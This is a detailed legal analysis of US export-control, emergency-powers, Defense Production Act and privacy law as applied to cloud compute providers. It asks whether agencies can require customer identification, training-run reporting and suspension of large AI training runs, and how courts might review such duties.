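The Biden administration last tried to address remote access to chips as part of a much larger plan, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*. Issued on January 13, 2025 and published two days later, the framework extended chip licensing worldwide, with exceptions for favored countries and approved data centers. It also placed the first export controls on the weights of some advanced AI models. Companies had until May 15 to comply (Faegre Drinker, 2025).

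After BIS announced that May that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, the rule's provisions remained in the regulations alongside older ones that BIS still applied, and companies had trouble telling them apart. BIS tried to clear this up with its May 2026 guidance. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items* explains that the promise of non-enforcement never covered the license requirement for chips going to companies with Chinese headquarters or parents, because that requirement predated the rule.

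The Export Control Reform Act (ECRA) is permanent, but duties imposed under it can end quickly. A provider that began preparing for the AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025 had about four months before the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) abandoned it, without action by Congress or a court. A November 2026 rule later removed most of its text, including the control on model weights.

### How the November 2026 rule works

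According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the rule is meant to stop companies from getting around chip restrictions by using data centers in third countries. The announcement says the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule.

The central provision is 15 CFR 744.24. Anyone who exports, reexports or transfers advanced chips needs a license if they know a data center will use the chips to provide a "significant" amount of computing power to certain customers. Those customers are companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. Johnson counts more than 20 such countries, including China, Iran and North Korea. BIS will decide license applications case by case.

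"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 in aggregate total processing performance (TPP), the measure of computing speed that US export rules use. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the figure applies to a single data center or to several "linked" ones, which share resources and balance work as a unified whole. An operator therefore can't avoid the rule by splitting a Chinese customer's work among linked data centers.

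A chip's TPP is its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it processes. The H100 performs about 989 trillion operations per second with 16-bit numbers, according to Nvidia's published specifications, so its TPP is 989 × 16 = 15,824. Dividing the threshold of 12,000,000 by 15,824 gives 758.3, so a customer passes it with its 759th H100.

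| Nvidia chip | Peak 16-bit speed (trillion operations per second) | TPP | Chips needed to pass 12,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 | 4,992 | 2,404 |
| H100 or H200 | 989 | 15,824 | 759 |
| B200 | about 2,250 | about 36,000 | 334 |

These speeds are for ordinary ("dense") calculations, the kind used in the export rules. Nvidia often advertises speeds twice as high, which are for calculations where the chip can skip some of the work.

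This threshold is low by the standards of the test case. At the earlier example's rate of 4 × 10^14 operations per second per chip, 759 H100s would need more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations. The customer with 20,000 chips has about 26 times the threshold number. The threshold also applies to the capacity a data center provides, which a provider can read from its contracts, rather than to the amount of computation a customer performs, which takes some measurement.

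Several other provisions make the rule harder to avoid:

- **Change of use.** Suppose a Japanese operator bought 2,000 H100s for local customers and later wants to rent 1,000 of them to a Chinese AI developer. The chips stay in the same racks, but the operator now needs a license. According to Morrison Foerster, this applies even to someone who had no part in the original export.
- **No minimum American content.** US export rules normally ignore a foreign-made product with only a small share of American parts. Here a covered American chip still counts after someone builds it into a foreign server.
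- **Existing services.** A data center that was already providing this much computing power to such customers must obtain a license within 90 days, by February 17, 2027, or "face future export restrictions".
- **Risky destinations.** Advanced chips now need a license to go to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. Companies with American headquarters or an American ultimate parent are exempt if the exporter files certain reports.

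An existing service that continues unchanged past the deadline may not involve any new export or transfer, so the license requirement may not apply to it. BIS can still penalize the operator by refusing it the next generation of chips, which is a serious threat in a business that replaces its hardware every few years.

BIS exempted "commercial recommender systems", such as those that choose products for online shoppers or posts for social media users, reasoning that they do not pose the same danger. A large Chinese retailer can therefore keep renting chips abroad to rank its products.

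### Following the chip

BIS made a cloud customer's access to a chip a reason to control the chip, without declaring that renting out computing power is itself an export. The legal theory depends on that distinction. ECRA expressly lets Commerce restrict exports for a listed end use, and supplying a Chinese AI company with computing power is, in ordinary language, a use of a chip. The theory looks sound for a first sale to a foreign data center.

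The change-of-use provision is easier to challenge. In the Japanese example, the operator could argue that it remains the end user and that its end use, running a cloud business, has not changed. BIS could reply that the chips once did calculations for Japanese companies and now do them for a Chinese one. I find BIS's reading more natural, since a rule about end use would achieve little if "cloud" covered every possible use. But that reading fits poorly with the 2009 opinion, in which BIS treated the provider as selling a service rather than supplying the customer with a computer.

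In the rule, BIS makes claims about the legal status of earlier data center projects that gave Chinese companies remote access. Morrison Foerster calls these claims "contestable". BIS describes the new control as "a logical extension of existing controls". If that meant some earlier projects had already needed licenses, their operators could face penalties for those projects. The 2009 opinion would give them a good defense, although BIS addressed it to one company and limited it to the facts that company had described.

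The theory fails for a data center in the United States. If Amazon buys chips for a site in Virginia and rents them to a company in Beijing, the chips never leave the country, so there is no export or reexport. There is no in-country transfer either, because the definition requires a change within a *foreign* country. BIS refers in the rule to data centers "wherever located", but the license requirement applies only if one of those three events occurs. A government lawyer might point to an earlier one, perhaps a handover between two companies in Taiwan, where most of these chips are made, but that would be a strained basis for regulating what happens in Virginia years later.

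As a result, a provider may need a license to rent a Chinese company 759 H100s in Tokyo but not 20,000 in Virginia. The sponsors of a bill introduced in June 2026 complained that adversaries could rent restricted chips from US-based providers, according to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026). The November rule does not appear to prevent such rentals.

The rule does not cover American customers, even when they rent chips abroad, unless they have a parent in an embargoed country or are obtaining the computing power for a company that has one. For example, it does not limit how many chips an independent American developer can rent in Tokyo, but it treats a Delaware company with a Chinese ultimate parent as Chinese.

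ECRA's list of controlled activities is the only part of the act that can cover a cloud service hosted in the United States. An American provider that knows it is helping a foreign intelligence service, or helping someone develop a biological weapon, may need a license even if no chip is exported. But this power covers only a few specific dangers, and the provider has to know about them. It therefore gives BIS little basis for requiring providers to check every large training run for danger.

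### Is checking ownership a capability duty?

BIS expects data centers, chip exporters and foreign chip factories to investigate their customers thoroughly. They must find out whether anyone in an embargoed country or Macau owns or controls a customer, even through other companies. For an overseas data center, this reverses the practical advice of 2009, when a provider did not have to ask about nationality.

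Establishing who owns a customer is a customer-identification duty, corresponding to part (a) of the test case. It takes corporate records, questions and perhaps an investigator, but no new equipment in the data center. The TPP threshold adds little to the work, because the operator already knows how many chips it has rented out.

The exception for recommender systems comes closer to part (b). A Chinese retailer may rent 1,000 H100s without a license to recommend products, but not to train a general-purpose language model. An operator that relies on the exception therefore has a reason to find out what the chips are doing, which the company that wrote to BIS in 2008 had said providers could not see. A written assurance from the customer may be enough if nothing contradicts it, and BIS has not prescribed any technical check. Still, a cautious operator might start measuring workloads to prove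 that the exception applies.

The rule therefore encourages monitoring but does not require operators to have the capability to do it. Operators can also avoid the problem entirely by turning away Chinese customers, which for many will be cheaper than building that capability.

### Conditions on licenses

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can use export licenses as a more direct way to make a company build oversight capabilities. When an export needs a license, the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA) lets Commerce impose "conditions or restrictions" on both US and foreign persons in return for granting it.

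In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) stopped presuming that it would deny licenses for certain chip sales to China and Macau and began considering them case by case (*Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, 2026). According to PolicyRisk's *Nvidia Chips Get Green Light for China with Strings Attached*, the policy covers chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and limited memory bandwidth, such as the H200. The faster B200 is well over the TPP limit.

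The text in the Federal Register (2026) attaches several terms to these sales:

- Shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half the amount shipped to customers for use in the United States.
- An independent laboratory must review every shipment before it leaves the United States.
- The company receiving the chips must use "rigorous" know-your-customer procedures to screen users and prevent unauthorized remote access.

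The last term imposes a modest capability duty that goes beyond keeping a file on each customer. To prevent unauthorized access, a data center needs working controls over who can log in and what they can reach. But the duty falls on a buyer in China, where BIS will find it hard to check whether the controls work. BIS's main remedy would be to refuse further sales.

BIS could ask for much more. Suppose an American cloud company needs a license to send 20,000 advanced chips to a new data center in the United Arab Emirates. BIS could require, as a condition of the license, that the operator identify its customers, log and report training runs above 10^26 operations, and be able to suspend a run on BIS's instructions. These requirements would cover all four parts of the test case. Because the conditions would attach to the chips, they could cover every customer of that data center, including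 Americans. The government would have to explain how monitoring an American customer served the purposes of export control, but it could point to the risk that the customer was renting on behalf of a forbidden user.

BIS's power to attach conditions to export licenses is the strongest authority for a capability duty in any of the three statutes, but it applies only where a license is required. A provider that installs chips in Virginia needs no export license, so BIS has nothing to attach conditions to. BIS also gives up some leverage over American companies in the five risky countries by letting them file reports instead of applying for licenses.

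The government could try to use export licenses to influence what companies do at home. Under the AI Diffusion Rule, an American company seeking the broadest authorization for its overseas data centers would have had to keep at least half of its AI computing power in the United States. BIS could similarly offer easier exports to companies that monitored training runs in all their data centers. Large providers that want to expand abroad might well accept, but a provider with no foreign business would have no reason to. A company that accepted could later argue that license conditions must relate to the exported chips.

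### What the Remote Access Security Act would add

The Remote Access Security Act, H.R. 2683, would let BIS regulate remote access to chips as well as their movement. The House passed it 369 to 22 on January 12, 2026 (Crowell & Moring, *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries' Remote Access*, 2026), and the Senate referred it to its banking committee (PolicySoup, *Remote Access Security Act*). In June, FDD Action was still urging Congress to pass the bill or its Senate companion (*H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act*, 2026). As of early December, there was no sign that the Senate had voted.

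The *Remote Access Security Act*, a bill in the U.S. Congress, defines remote access as a foreign person's use of a controlled item over a network from somewhere other than the item's location. The Secretary of Commerce must also determine that the use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. The definition does not require the item to have left the United States, so BIS could require a license before a provider in Virginia rented chips to a customer in Beijing. The definition covers negligent as well as deliberate access, which would give providers a strong reason to check their customers, but the bill does not lower the standard of proof for crimes.

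The bill then inserts "remote access" throughout ECRA. BIS could license remote access, attach conditions to the licenses, require compliance measures and penalize providers that gave access unlawfully. Commerce's task of monitoring shipments would extend to remote access. These changes would support parts (a) to (d) for foreign customers of American data centers, probably through license conditions like those in the Emirati example. But they would not create an express duty to build anything, and BIS would have to justify each technical requirement as a way to control foreign access.

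The Remote Access Security Act that the House passed applies to any "foreign person", so BIS could use it for a customer in France if the Secretary found a serious enough risk. It would not cover an American developer renting chips in Virginia. In the debate recorded in the Congressional Record's *Remote Access Security Act* (2026), Representative Michael Baumgartner described the bill as covering people from Russia, Iran, North Korea and China, but the text contains no such list.

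Opponents of the November rule could also quote the House debate. The bill's sponsor, Representative Michael Lawler, told the House that "physical export controls do not apply to remote access of items". As an example of what the bill would allow, Baumgartner described a license requirement for a Chinese firm renting advanced chips in an overseas data center. BIS imposed nearly the same requirement ten months later without the bill. A challenger could argue that the House would not have voted to grant this power if BIS already had it.

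The House's passage of the bill in 2026 is limited evidence that BIS lacks power over remote access under existing law. One house of Congress can't change the meaning of a 2018 statute by passing a bill, and members often vote to make an uncertain power explicit. Representative Gabe Amo said only that existing law did "not explicitly cover" remote access, and he credited the AI Diffusion Rule with steps to prevent it. The November rule also stays closer to ECRA than the bill does, because it applies only when there is an export, reexport or transfer. The debate is better evidence about chips that never leave the United States. The text of ECRA, BIS's 2009 opinion and the sponsor's account of the law all indicate that BIS needs new legislation before it can license ordinary cloud rentals from American data centers.

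## Whether courts would accept older statutes as authority for new compute duties

IEEPA, the DPA and ECRA do not mention cloud compute providers, so a provider that objected to a new duty could ask a court whether the statute's general words cover it. Recent Supreme Court decisions have made such cases harder for the government to win. Judges no longer defer to an agency's reading of an unclear law, and they expect clearer wording when the government claims a very large power. In February 2026 the Court ruled against the government on the meaning of IEEPA.

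### Judges decide what a statute means

For 40 years, courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute it administered. The FCC benefited from this practice, known as *Chevron* deference, when it extended CALEA to broadband. The Supreme Court ended the practice in June 2024 in *Loper Bright*. Under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), judges must now decide for themselves whether an agency has stayed within its authority, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). The vote was 6–2 in *Loper Bright*, in which Justice Jackson took no part, and 6–3 in *Relentless*, which was decided with it, according to the American Constitution Society's *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo and Relentless, Inc. v. Department of Commerce*.

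Congress can still leave a choice to the executive, and courts must respect that choice if it stays within the limits Congress set. Section 705 of the DPA, for example, lets the President obtain information "in his discretion". A judge would probably give BIS some room to choose what to ask AI companies, but would decide independently whether a power over "records" covers detection equipment.

### What counts as "major"

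The major questions doctrine makes the government's task harder still. In 2015 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) adopted a plan to cut emissions by shifting electricity generation away from coal. It relied on its power to identify the "best system of emission reduction" for power plants. The Supreme Court ruled 6–3 in 2022 that the plan exceeded the agency's authority (FindLaw). In extraordinary cases, the Court required "clear congressional authorization" rather than a merely plausible reading of the text (reprinted in Barnett and Blackman, *Constitutional Law*, 2022). Whether a case is extraordinary depends on the history and breadth of the power the agency claims and on that power's economic and political significance, according to Jenner & Block's *West Virginia v. EPA*.

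Chief Justice Roberts gave these examples in the tariff case, the U.S. Supreme Court's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026):

| Case | What the statute covered | What the government tried to do | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Alabama Association of Realtors* (2021) | Preventing the spread of disease | Ban evictions during the pandemic | Nearly $50 billion |
| *NFIB v. OSHA* (2022) | Safe and healthful workplaces | Impose a vaccine mandate | 84 million people |
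| *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) | The "best system of emission reduction" | Force a national move away from coal | Billions of dollars in compliance costs |
| *Biden v. Nebraska* (2023) | Power to "waive or modify" student-aid rules | Cancel student debt | $430 billion |

Justice Kavanaugh's dissent in the tariff case sorts the evidence that courts consider into four kinds:

- **Novelty.** Courts are suspicious when the executive uses an old statute on a new and different problem, especially if Congress has repeatedly declined to pass a law granting the power.
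- **Past readings.** It counts against an agency if it never claimed the power before, or said that it lacked it.
- **Expertise.** The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had no particular competence in rental housing, for instance.
- **Wording.** Congress is unlikely to have placed a huge power in an obscure phrase or a minor provision.

The compute proposals look small beside these cases. BIS's highest estimate for its customer-identification rule was $172 million a year, and the figure for the eviction ban was about 290 times as large. Congress also has not repeatedly rejected compute oversight. The Remote Access Security Act passed the House and is pending in the Senate, which is weaker evidence against existing agency authority than a series of defeats would be.

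Courts look at the breadth of the power claimed as well as the cost of the first rule issued under it. If the government defended an inexpensive reporting rule by arguing that IEEPA lets it put any condition on any data center with foreign customers, it would turn a modest case into a major one. It would do better to claim only the authority that the rule needs.

### The 2026 tariff decision

President Trump declared emergencies over drug trafficking and trade deficits, and used IEEPA to impose tariffs on nearly every trading partner. The statute lets the President "regulate" the "importation" of foreign property. In *Learning Resources*, the Supreme Court held 6–3 that this power does not include imposing tariffs.

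Roberts wrote for the majority that to "regulate" ordinarily means to control something or direct it by rule. Many federal laws grant a power to regulate, but the government could not name one in which that power included the power to tax. When Congress does delegate its tariff power, it uses words such as "duty" and usually limits the rate, the duration or the procedure. The government's reading would also have made IEEPA partly unconstitutional, because the statute covers exports as well as imports and the Constitution forbids taxes on exports.

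The six justices in the majority agreed on this reading, but only Roberts, Gorsuch and Barrett also relied on the major questions doctrine. Kagan, Sotomayor and Jackson thought ordinary interpretation was enough. Kagan pointed out that IEEPA's nine verbs and eleven kinds of transaction combine to make 99 permitted actions, and that none of the other 98 raises revenue. Jackson also relied on committee reports, which described a power to control or freeze foreign property.

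The three justices who used the major questions doctrine disagree about it. Gorsuch wants Congress to speak clearly before a court will find that it delegated a major power. Barrett treats the doctrine as part of reading words in context, and would accept less explicit evidence that Congress did so. She would therefore be more likely than Gorsuch to uphold a compute rule that fit a statute's general scheme but wasn't spelled out in its text.

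Kavanaugh, joined by Thomas and Alito, argued in dissent that tariffs are a traditional way to regulate imports. President Nixon's lawyers had relied on the same words in an earlier statute to defend his 1971 tariffs, and an appeals court had agreed. Kavanaugh thought the authorization was clear, and that the major questions doctrine should not apply to foreign affairs in any case. Thomas added that Congress may freely delegate power over foreign trade, but not the power to make rules that deprive people of life, liberty or property. He included the regulation of interstate commerce in the power Congress may not delegate, so his vote for the tariffs does not suggest that he would uphold oversight duties on purely American cloud business.

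Roberts rejected a foreign-affairs exception to the major questions doctrine for tariffs, mainly because the Constitution gives the peacetime tariff power to Congress alone, but he left room for a different answer where the President has some independent authority. Kavanaugh counted six justices who would not apply the doctrine to foreign affairs: the three dissenters and the three who do not accept it at all. He called the question at least open. Arnold & Porter's *Supreme Court's Tariffs Ruling Answers Some Major Questions, Leaves Others Open* (2026) reflects the same uncertainty in its title. Venable's *Supreme Court Invalidates IEEPA Tariffs with Justices Split on Major Questions Doctrine* (2026) predicts that the decision will influence how lower courts treat claims of executive power generally.

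Six of the nine justices who decided the tariff case accept the major questions doctrine in domestic cases, including the three dissenters, who have joined rulings that applied it against the government. The parts of the test case that cover American customers would therefore face a more skeptical court than the parts that cover foreigners.

Specialists in AI law were cautious even before this decision. The Institute for Law & AI's 2024 memo, *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, ranks the DPA, export controls and IEEPA among the most promising existing powers, but concludes that they could not support a complete system for tracking and licensing advanced AI. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) likewise starts from the principle that an agency's authority to restrict AI research must come from Congress.

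### IEEPA: stronger for foreign customers

The majority in the tariff case expressly declined to define the outer limits of the power to regulate imports, and the case did not involve IEEPA's separate power over records. Roberts described the statute's verbs as ways of sanctioning foreigners or "controlling domestic actors engaged in foreign commerce", a phrase that fits an American provider renting chips to a company abroad. Kagan gave quotas and quarantines as proper uses of the statute. A quarantine requires an importer to hold goods until they pass a check, much as a compute duty would require a provider to check a foreign customer before opening an account, and neither measure raises revenue.

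A challenger to the full test case would probably argue as follows:

1. IEEPA lists the President's powers in detail, and the list does not mention installing monitoring equipment.
2. Congress uses explicit language for such duties, as it did for wiretap capability in CALEA and for identifying bank customers in the USA PATRIOT Act.
3. No President used IEEPA to demand identity checks from cloud providers until 2021, 44 years after Congress passed it.
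4. A provider's own machines and its American customers' accounts are not foreign property.
5. The rule therefore goes beyond the statute.

The government has good answers to some of these arguments. The text gives it power to "investigate" and to require "a full record", so the first premise does little to undermine identification and reporting duties. The third premise is weak because commercial cloud computing did not exist for most of those 44 years. The Treasury's sanctions regulations have long required companies to keep records of covered transactions, and since March 2025 they have had to keep them for ten years. The January 2025 bulk-data rule goes further and requires security controls.

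The second premise is more serious because the majority in the tariff case reasoned from Congress's drafting habits in much the same way. The government's best reply is that taxing is a different kind of power from those IEEPA lists, while placing a condition on a foreign transaction is a form of regulation. That reply works for a provider's foreign business but does not address the fourth premise.

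A duty to report foreign customers' training runs is the safest part of the test case under IEEPA, closely followed by a duty to identify those customers. An order to cut off a particular foreign customer would also be fairly safe, because Presidents normally use the statute to block transactions. A general duty to install detection or shutdown systems is much riskier, and the weakest claim would be that IEEPA lets the government monitor or suspend American customers' runs.

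The government would also ask judges to defer to its view of the threat. Two rulings in Anthropic's challenge to its designation as a supply-chain risk suggest that judges' willingness to defer can vary. In April 2026, an appeals court refused to pause the designation. The court did not want judges to manage how the Pentagon obtained AI during an active military conflict, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk*. In August, Judge Rita Lin ruled that the designation was unlawful and violated Anthropic's constitutional rights. She wrote that national security is "not a blank check" for retaliation (Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026)). She also called the government's record "slim" (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026)).

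These rulings concerned other laws and an apparent act of retaliation, so they are only indirect evidence of how courts would treat a general rule for cloud providers. BIS would have a stronger case if it could show how foreign hackers or AI developers had used American data centers.

### The DPA: reporting is defensible, building is not

The DPA gives the government a clearer power over American companies, but a weaker claim to a foreign-affairs exception. Kavanaugh's reasoning also covers national security, so the government could argue that a statute about national defense deserves the same treatment. A court might hesitate to accept that argument for a rule that mainly affected ordinary commercial work inside the United States.

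Challengers to quarterly training reports would first point to section 705's place in the act. *Kicking the Tires* (Ball and Frazier 2026) describes Title VII, which contains the section, as a "potpourri" of provisions that mostly help to administer the rest. The challengers would then argue that Congress would not have placed a permanent system of AI supervision in such a minor provision. The Institute for Law & AI also considers indefinite reporting unusual, and notes that President George H. W. Bush objected in 1992 to using section 705 in peacetime even for industrial surveys.

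The government could point to the word "reports" in the section and to BIS's long use of the section, which, according to the Institute, included a 1994 assessment of the American AI sector. A report from about 15 companies would cost very little compared with the programs the Court has struck down. The government could also cite *Biden v. Missouri* (2022), in which the Court upheld a vaccine mandate for health workers under a general power over safety at healthcare facilities. That mandate was a large step, but it resembled conditions the agency already imposed, and a recurring AI survey could similarly resemble BIS's earlier work.

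The government probably has the better argument on basic reporting. The Institute's author also finds two common objections legally dubious: that the DPA covers only production, and that AI is not a national emergency. Ball and Frazier are more skeptical, but they address a requirement to hand over a model for government testing before release. They think this requirement fits poorly with a power to inspect books and records, but that objection applies much less to a duty to report the size and date of a training run.

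Reporting is therefore the safest part of the test case under the DPA, followed by logging from existing billing records. Identity checks are weaker, and suspension is weakest because section 705 has no wording to support a shutdown duty. The government would probably lose on that duty under *Loper Bright* before a court reached the major questions doctrine.

Courts would not easily accept Title I of the Defense Production Act as authority for these duties. The Institute considers whether the government could allocate scarce chips only to companies that met safety requirements, but calls this an unprecedentedly aggressive use of the act. The government has not used the allocation power since the end of the Cold War. That history, together with the importance of chips to the economy, would leave the claim obviously open to challenge under the major questions doctrine.

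The Institute is more optimistic about federal contracts. Its memo argues that the President could require AI safety conditions in them under procurement law, which courts have often read broadly. The largest cloud providers all sell to the government, so such conditions could cover a lot of computing power. The Institute may be too confident, because in 2022 a federal appeals court held that the same law probably did not authorize a vaccine mandate for contractors' employees.

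### ECRA: weak at home but hard to challenge

*Loper Bright* rests on the APA, whose provisions on judicial review do not apply to ECRA. A company challenging a rule would therefore have to argue that BIS acted plainly outside its powers, a long-shot claim that the Supreme Court compared to a Hail Mary pass in *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025). A company facing a penalty could still argue in its defense that the rule was invalid, but few would break an export rule to test it.

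If a judge reached the merits, a provider challenging a duty on its American data centers would argue that nothing had been exported, and would quote BIS's 2009 opinion on cloud computing. The Supreme Court relied partly on an agency's past statements in 2000, when it rejected the Food and Drug Administration's attempt to regulate tobacco after the agency had repeatedly said that it lacked the power.

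The government could defend the November 2026 rule more easily because that rule is tied to the movement of chips. Export licensing is also central to BIS's expertise and closely related to foreign policy, which would help against a major questions challenge. Neither point would help much in defending a general duty on American data centers.

In a much more ambitious move in June 2026, Commerce sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter, a private notice that a particular company needs an export license. The letter required a license before any foreign national could use the Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, even inside the United States. According to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply. It could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone, as The Next Web (2026) reported.

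Commerce cited ECRA's provision for interim controls on emerging technologies and a BIS regulation on licenses for specific exports, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* says the regulation was written for military-intelligence uses by certain countries. The essay's main objection is that a user who sends a prompt and gets an answer never receives the model, so it is a considerable stretch to say Anthropic exported it. The government could reply that users can copy some of a model's abilities by training another model on its answers. According to the essay, this probably would not be enough, because BIS has said that potential access alone does not count as releasing a technology.

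Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that Commerce regularly sends such letters to chip exporters, but finds the breadth of this one unprecedented. Members of Congress also asked Commerce to identify every power it was relying on (Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026)). Commerce's letter shows what officials were willing to attempt, but the department withdrew the controls on June 30, which left the legal question unanswered.

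All four parts of the test case are safest under ECRA when BIS makes them conditions of a license to send chips abroad, and identifying customers is the safest of the four. According to PolicyRisk, BIS already requires something similar for certain chip sales, where exporters must list intended remote users who are in China, Russia or six other places, or whose parent companies are there. Suspension would be harder to defend if it covered customers who posed no export risk. For chips installed in the United States, the legal case for detection is about as weak as the case for suspension.

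### Who could sue, and why no court has ruled

Courts normally review an agency's decision only once it is final. The customer-identification rule and the 2024 training-report rule were never finalized, so neither imposed a legal duty that companies could challenge. Companies could have contested the compulsory first DPA survey, but no challenge is publicly known. The survey was confidential and went to only a few companies, which had little to gain from a public dispute over safety information. AI developers also depend on the government's goodwill. The Center for American Progress argues that OpenAI had the government's treatment of Anthropic in mind when it agreed to limit the release of its GPT-5.6 model in mid-2026.

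A dispute can also end before a judge decides it if the government backs down. Legion LegalTech, a software company that used Fable 5, sued over the June directive on June 23, and Commerce withdrew the directive a week later. But in *West Virginia*, the Court decided the case even though the EPA had said it would not enforce the old plan, because a lower court's judgment purported to revive the plan (Congressional Research Service, 2022). No comparable judgment exists for the compute proposals.

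If the government issued a final rule like the test case, cloud compute providers would have the clearest standing, which is the right to sue over a concrete injury. They would have to pay for compliance or risk penalties, and since 1967 the Supreme Court has generally let companies in that position sue before breaking a rule. A trade association could sue on their behalf. The duty to build a shutdown system would be ripe for review at once because providers would have to spend money immediately, but a judge might postpone arguments about how officials would use the system until officials ordered a suspension.

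Customers could sue if the rule denied them service or forced them to hand over information. Legion based its claim on a contractual right to use Fable 5, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). A customer who feared that officials might read a provider's logs would have more trouble establishing standing, because the Supreme Court held in *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013) that a speculative fear of surveillance was not enough. People who thought the rule too lenient would normally lack standing.

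Even a successful challenge could come too late to save a provider much money. Lower courts ruled against the IEEPA tariffs in May 2025 but paused their own decisions, so the tariffs stayed in force until the Supreme Court ruled about nine months later, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). Importers could seek refunds, but a provider that had spent those months building a detection system probably could not recover the cost.

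## Privacy statutes and constitutional limits on compelled oversight

Even if a court found that IEEPA, the DPA or ECRA authorized a reporting duty, the Stored Communications Act of 1986 could still stop cloud compute providers from complying, because it forbids them to give the government records about their customers except in listed circumstances. Congress could amend that act, but the Fourth Amendment would still limit searches and the First Amendment would still limit compelled speech, whether the duty came from an agency or a statute.

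### Which cloud services the act covers

The act applies to a "remote computing service", which *18 USC 2711* defines as "the provision to the public of computer storage or processing services" over an electronic communications system. In 1986 Congress had in mind businesses such as hospitals and banks, which sent data to outside companies' computers for processing. Renting out AI chips is a modern version of the same service, so IaaS easily fits the definition. A federal appeals court held in 2011 that the act protects foreign customers as well as Americans.

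The words "to the public" may exclude some of the largest training runs. A developer that trains in its own data center is not serving the public. A data center that a cloud company builds for one developer is harder to classify. The Justice Department's manual on electronic evidence treats a service as public if anyone can get it by following the sign-up procedure and paying the fee, and a privately negotiated contract for a whole site hardly fits that description.

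### What a provider may not tell the government

Section 2702 bans the disclosure of contents and of records separately. A provider may not knowingly divulge to anyone the contents of communications that it holds only to store or process them for a customer. This ban also covers material created by processing what the customer sent, which fairly describes a trained model's weights.

The ban on disclosing other customer records applies only to disclosure to a "governmental entity", which includes every federal agency and therefore BIS. A provider may give these records to a private company if its contracts allow, so it could report training runs to an independent auditor. Customers would object, however, if the auditor passed everything on to BIS.

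The main exceptions appear in the U.S. Code's *Voluntary disclosure of customer communications or records*. A provider may disclose records with the customer's consent, or when disclosure is a necessary part of providing the service or protecting the provider's own property. It may also disclose them if it believes in good faith that an emergency threatens death or serious injury. A routine report on a training run does not fit the emergency exception.

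### A training log that BIS wants to see

Suppose an American startup rents 20,000 chips for 145 days, and the provider logs the run. A BIS rule requires the provider to send in the log within 15 days. Under Section 2703, the process for compelling disclosure to the government depends on the kind of information.

| Part of the log | Category under the act | What the government normally needs |
|---|---|---|
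| Customer's name, address and means of payment | Basic subscriber information | A subpoena authorized by statute |
| Session times and types of service used | Basic subscriber information | A subpoena authorized by statute |
| Utilization and estimated operations | Other customer records | A court order or a warrant |
| Code, training data and model weights | Contents | In practice, a warrant |

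A standing reporting rule is not a subpoena, a court order or a warrant. BIS could issue a subpoena under either the DPA or ECRA. If a judge accepted "20,000 H100 chips" as a type of service, BIS could estimate the operations itself from the chip count and session times. But BIS would normally need to know which customer to ask about, and the reporting rule is meant to identify customers it has not noticed.

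The court order is even less useful, because the government must offer specific facts showing that the records are relevant to an ongoing criminal investigation, and training a large model is not a crime. Section 2703 gives BIS no way to compel disclosure of the operation count for a lawful run by a company that nobody suspects. Under the U.S. Code, an official can require a provider to preserve records for 90 days, and for another 90 on a renewed request, but this does not let BIS read the log.

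### Whether a rule can override the ban

The government would argue that IEEPA lets it demand "complete information" from "any person", and that a cloud provider is a person. For a rule under ECRA, it could add that Congress passed that act in 2018, long after the privacy law. No court appears to have decided whether an agency rule under such a general statute can override section 2702.

The provider probably has the better argument. When two laws overlap, courts try to give effect to both, and they rarely conclude that a general statute has implicitly displaced a specific one. The Stored Communications Act also has no clause that makes it give way to reporting rules, though Congress had put one in an earlier privacy law. The Right to Financial Privacy Act of 1978 states that it does not authorize banks to withhold information that they must report under a federal statute "or rule promulgated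 thereunder".

A provider might still comply with an IEEPA rule that requires it to disclose customer records, because defying the rule could bring a penalty of twice the contract's value. Customers could sue the provider over the disclosure, but good-faith reliance on a statutory authorization is a complete defense. The first challenge to the rule might therefore come from a customer.

BIS could also design the duty to avoid the ban:

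- **Consent.** BIS could make customers' consent to reporting a condition of renting chips to foreigners under IEEPA, or of an export license under ECRA. A customer could argue that consent the government requires is not real consent. BIS has no comparable condition to impose on a purely American rental.
- **Reports from the developer.** The act restricts what providers disclose about their customers, and a developer may report its own training. Executive Order 14110 used this approach for American companies.
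- **Totals.** A provider could report its overall capacity, or the number of large runs it hosted, without revealing anything about a particular customer.

A new act could solve the problem in one sentence, either by requiring reports "notwithstanding section 2702" or by adding them to that section's exceptions. Congress added an exception for child sexual abuse material, which providers of remote computing must report to a national clearinghouse when they learn of it. But the reporting law expressly does not require providers to monitor customers or search for such material. Part (b) of the test case would require providers to look for large training runs, so Congress would have to go further than it did in that law.

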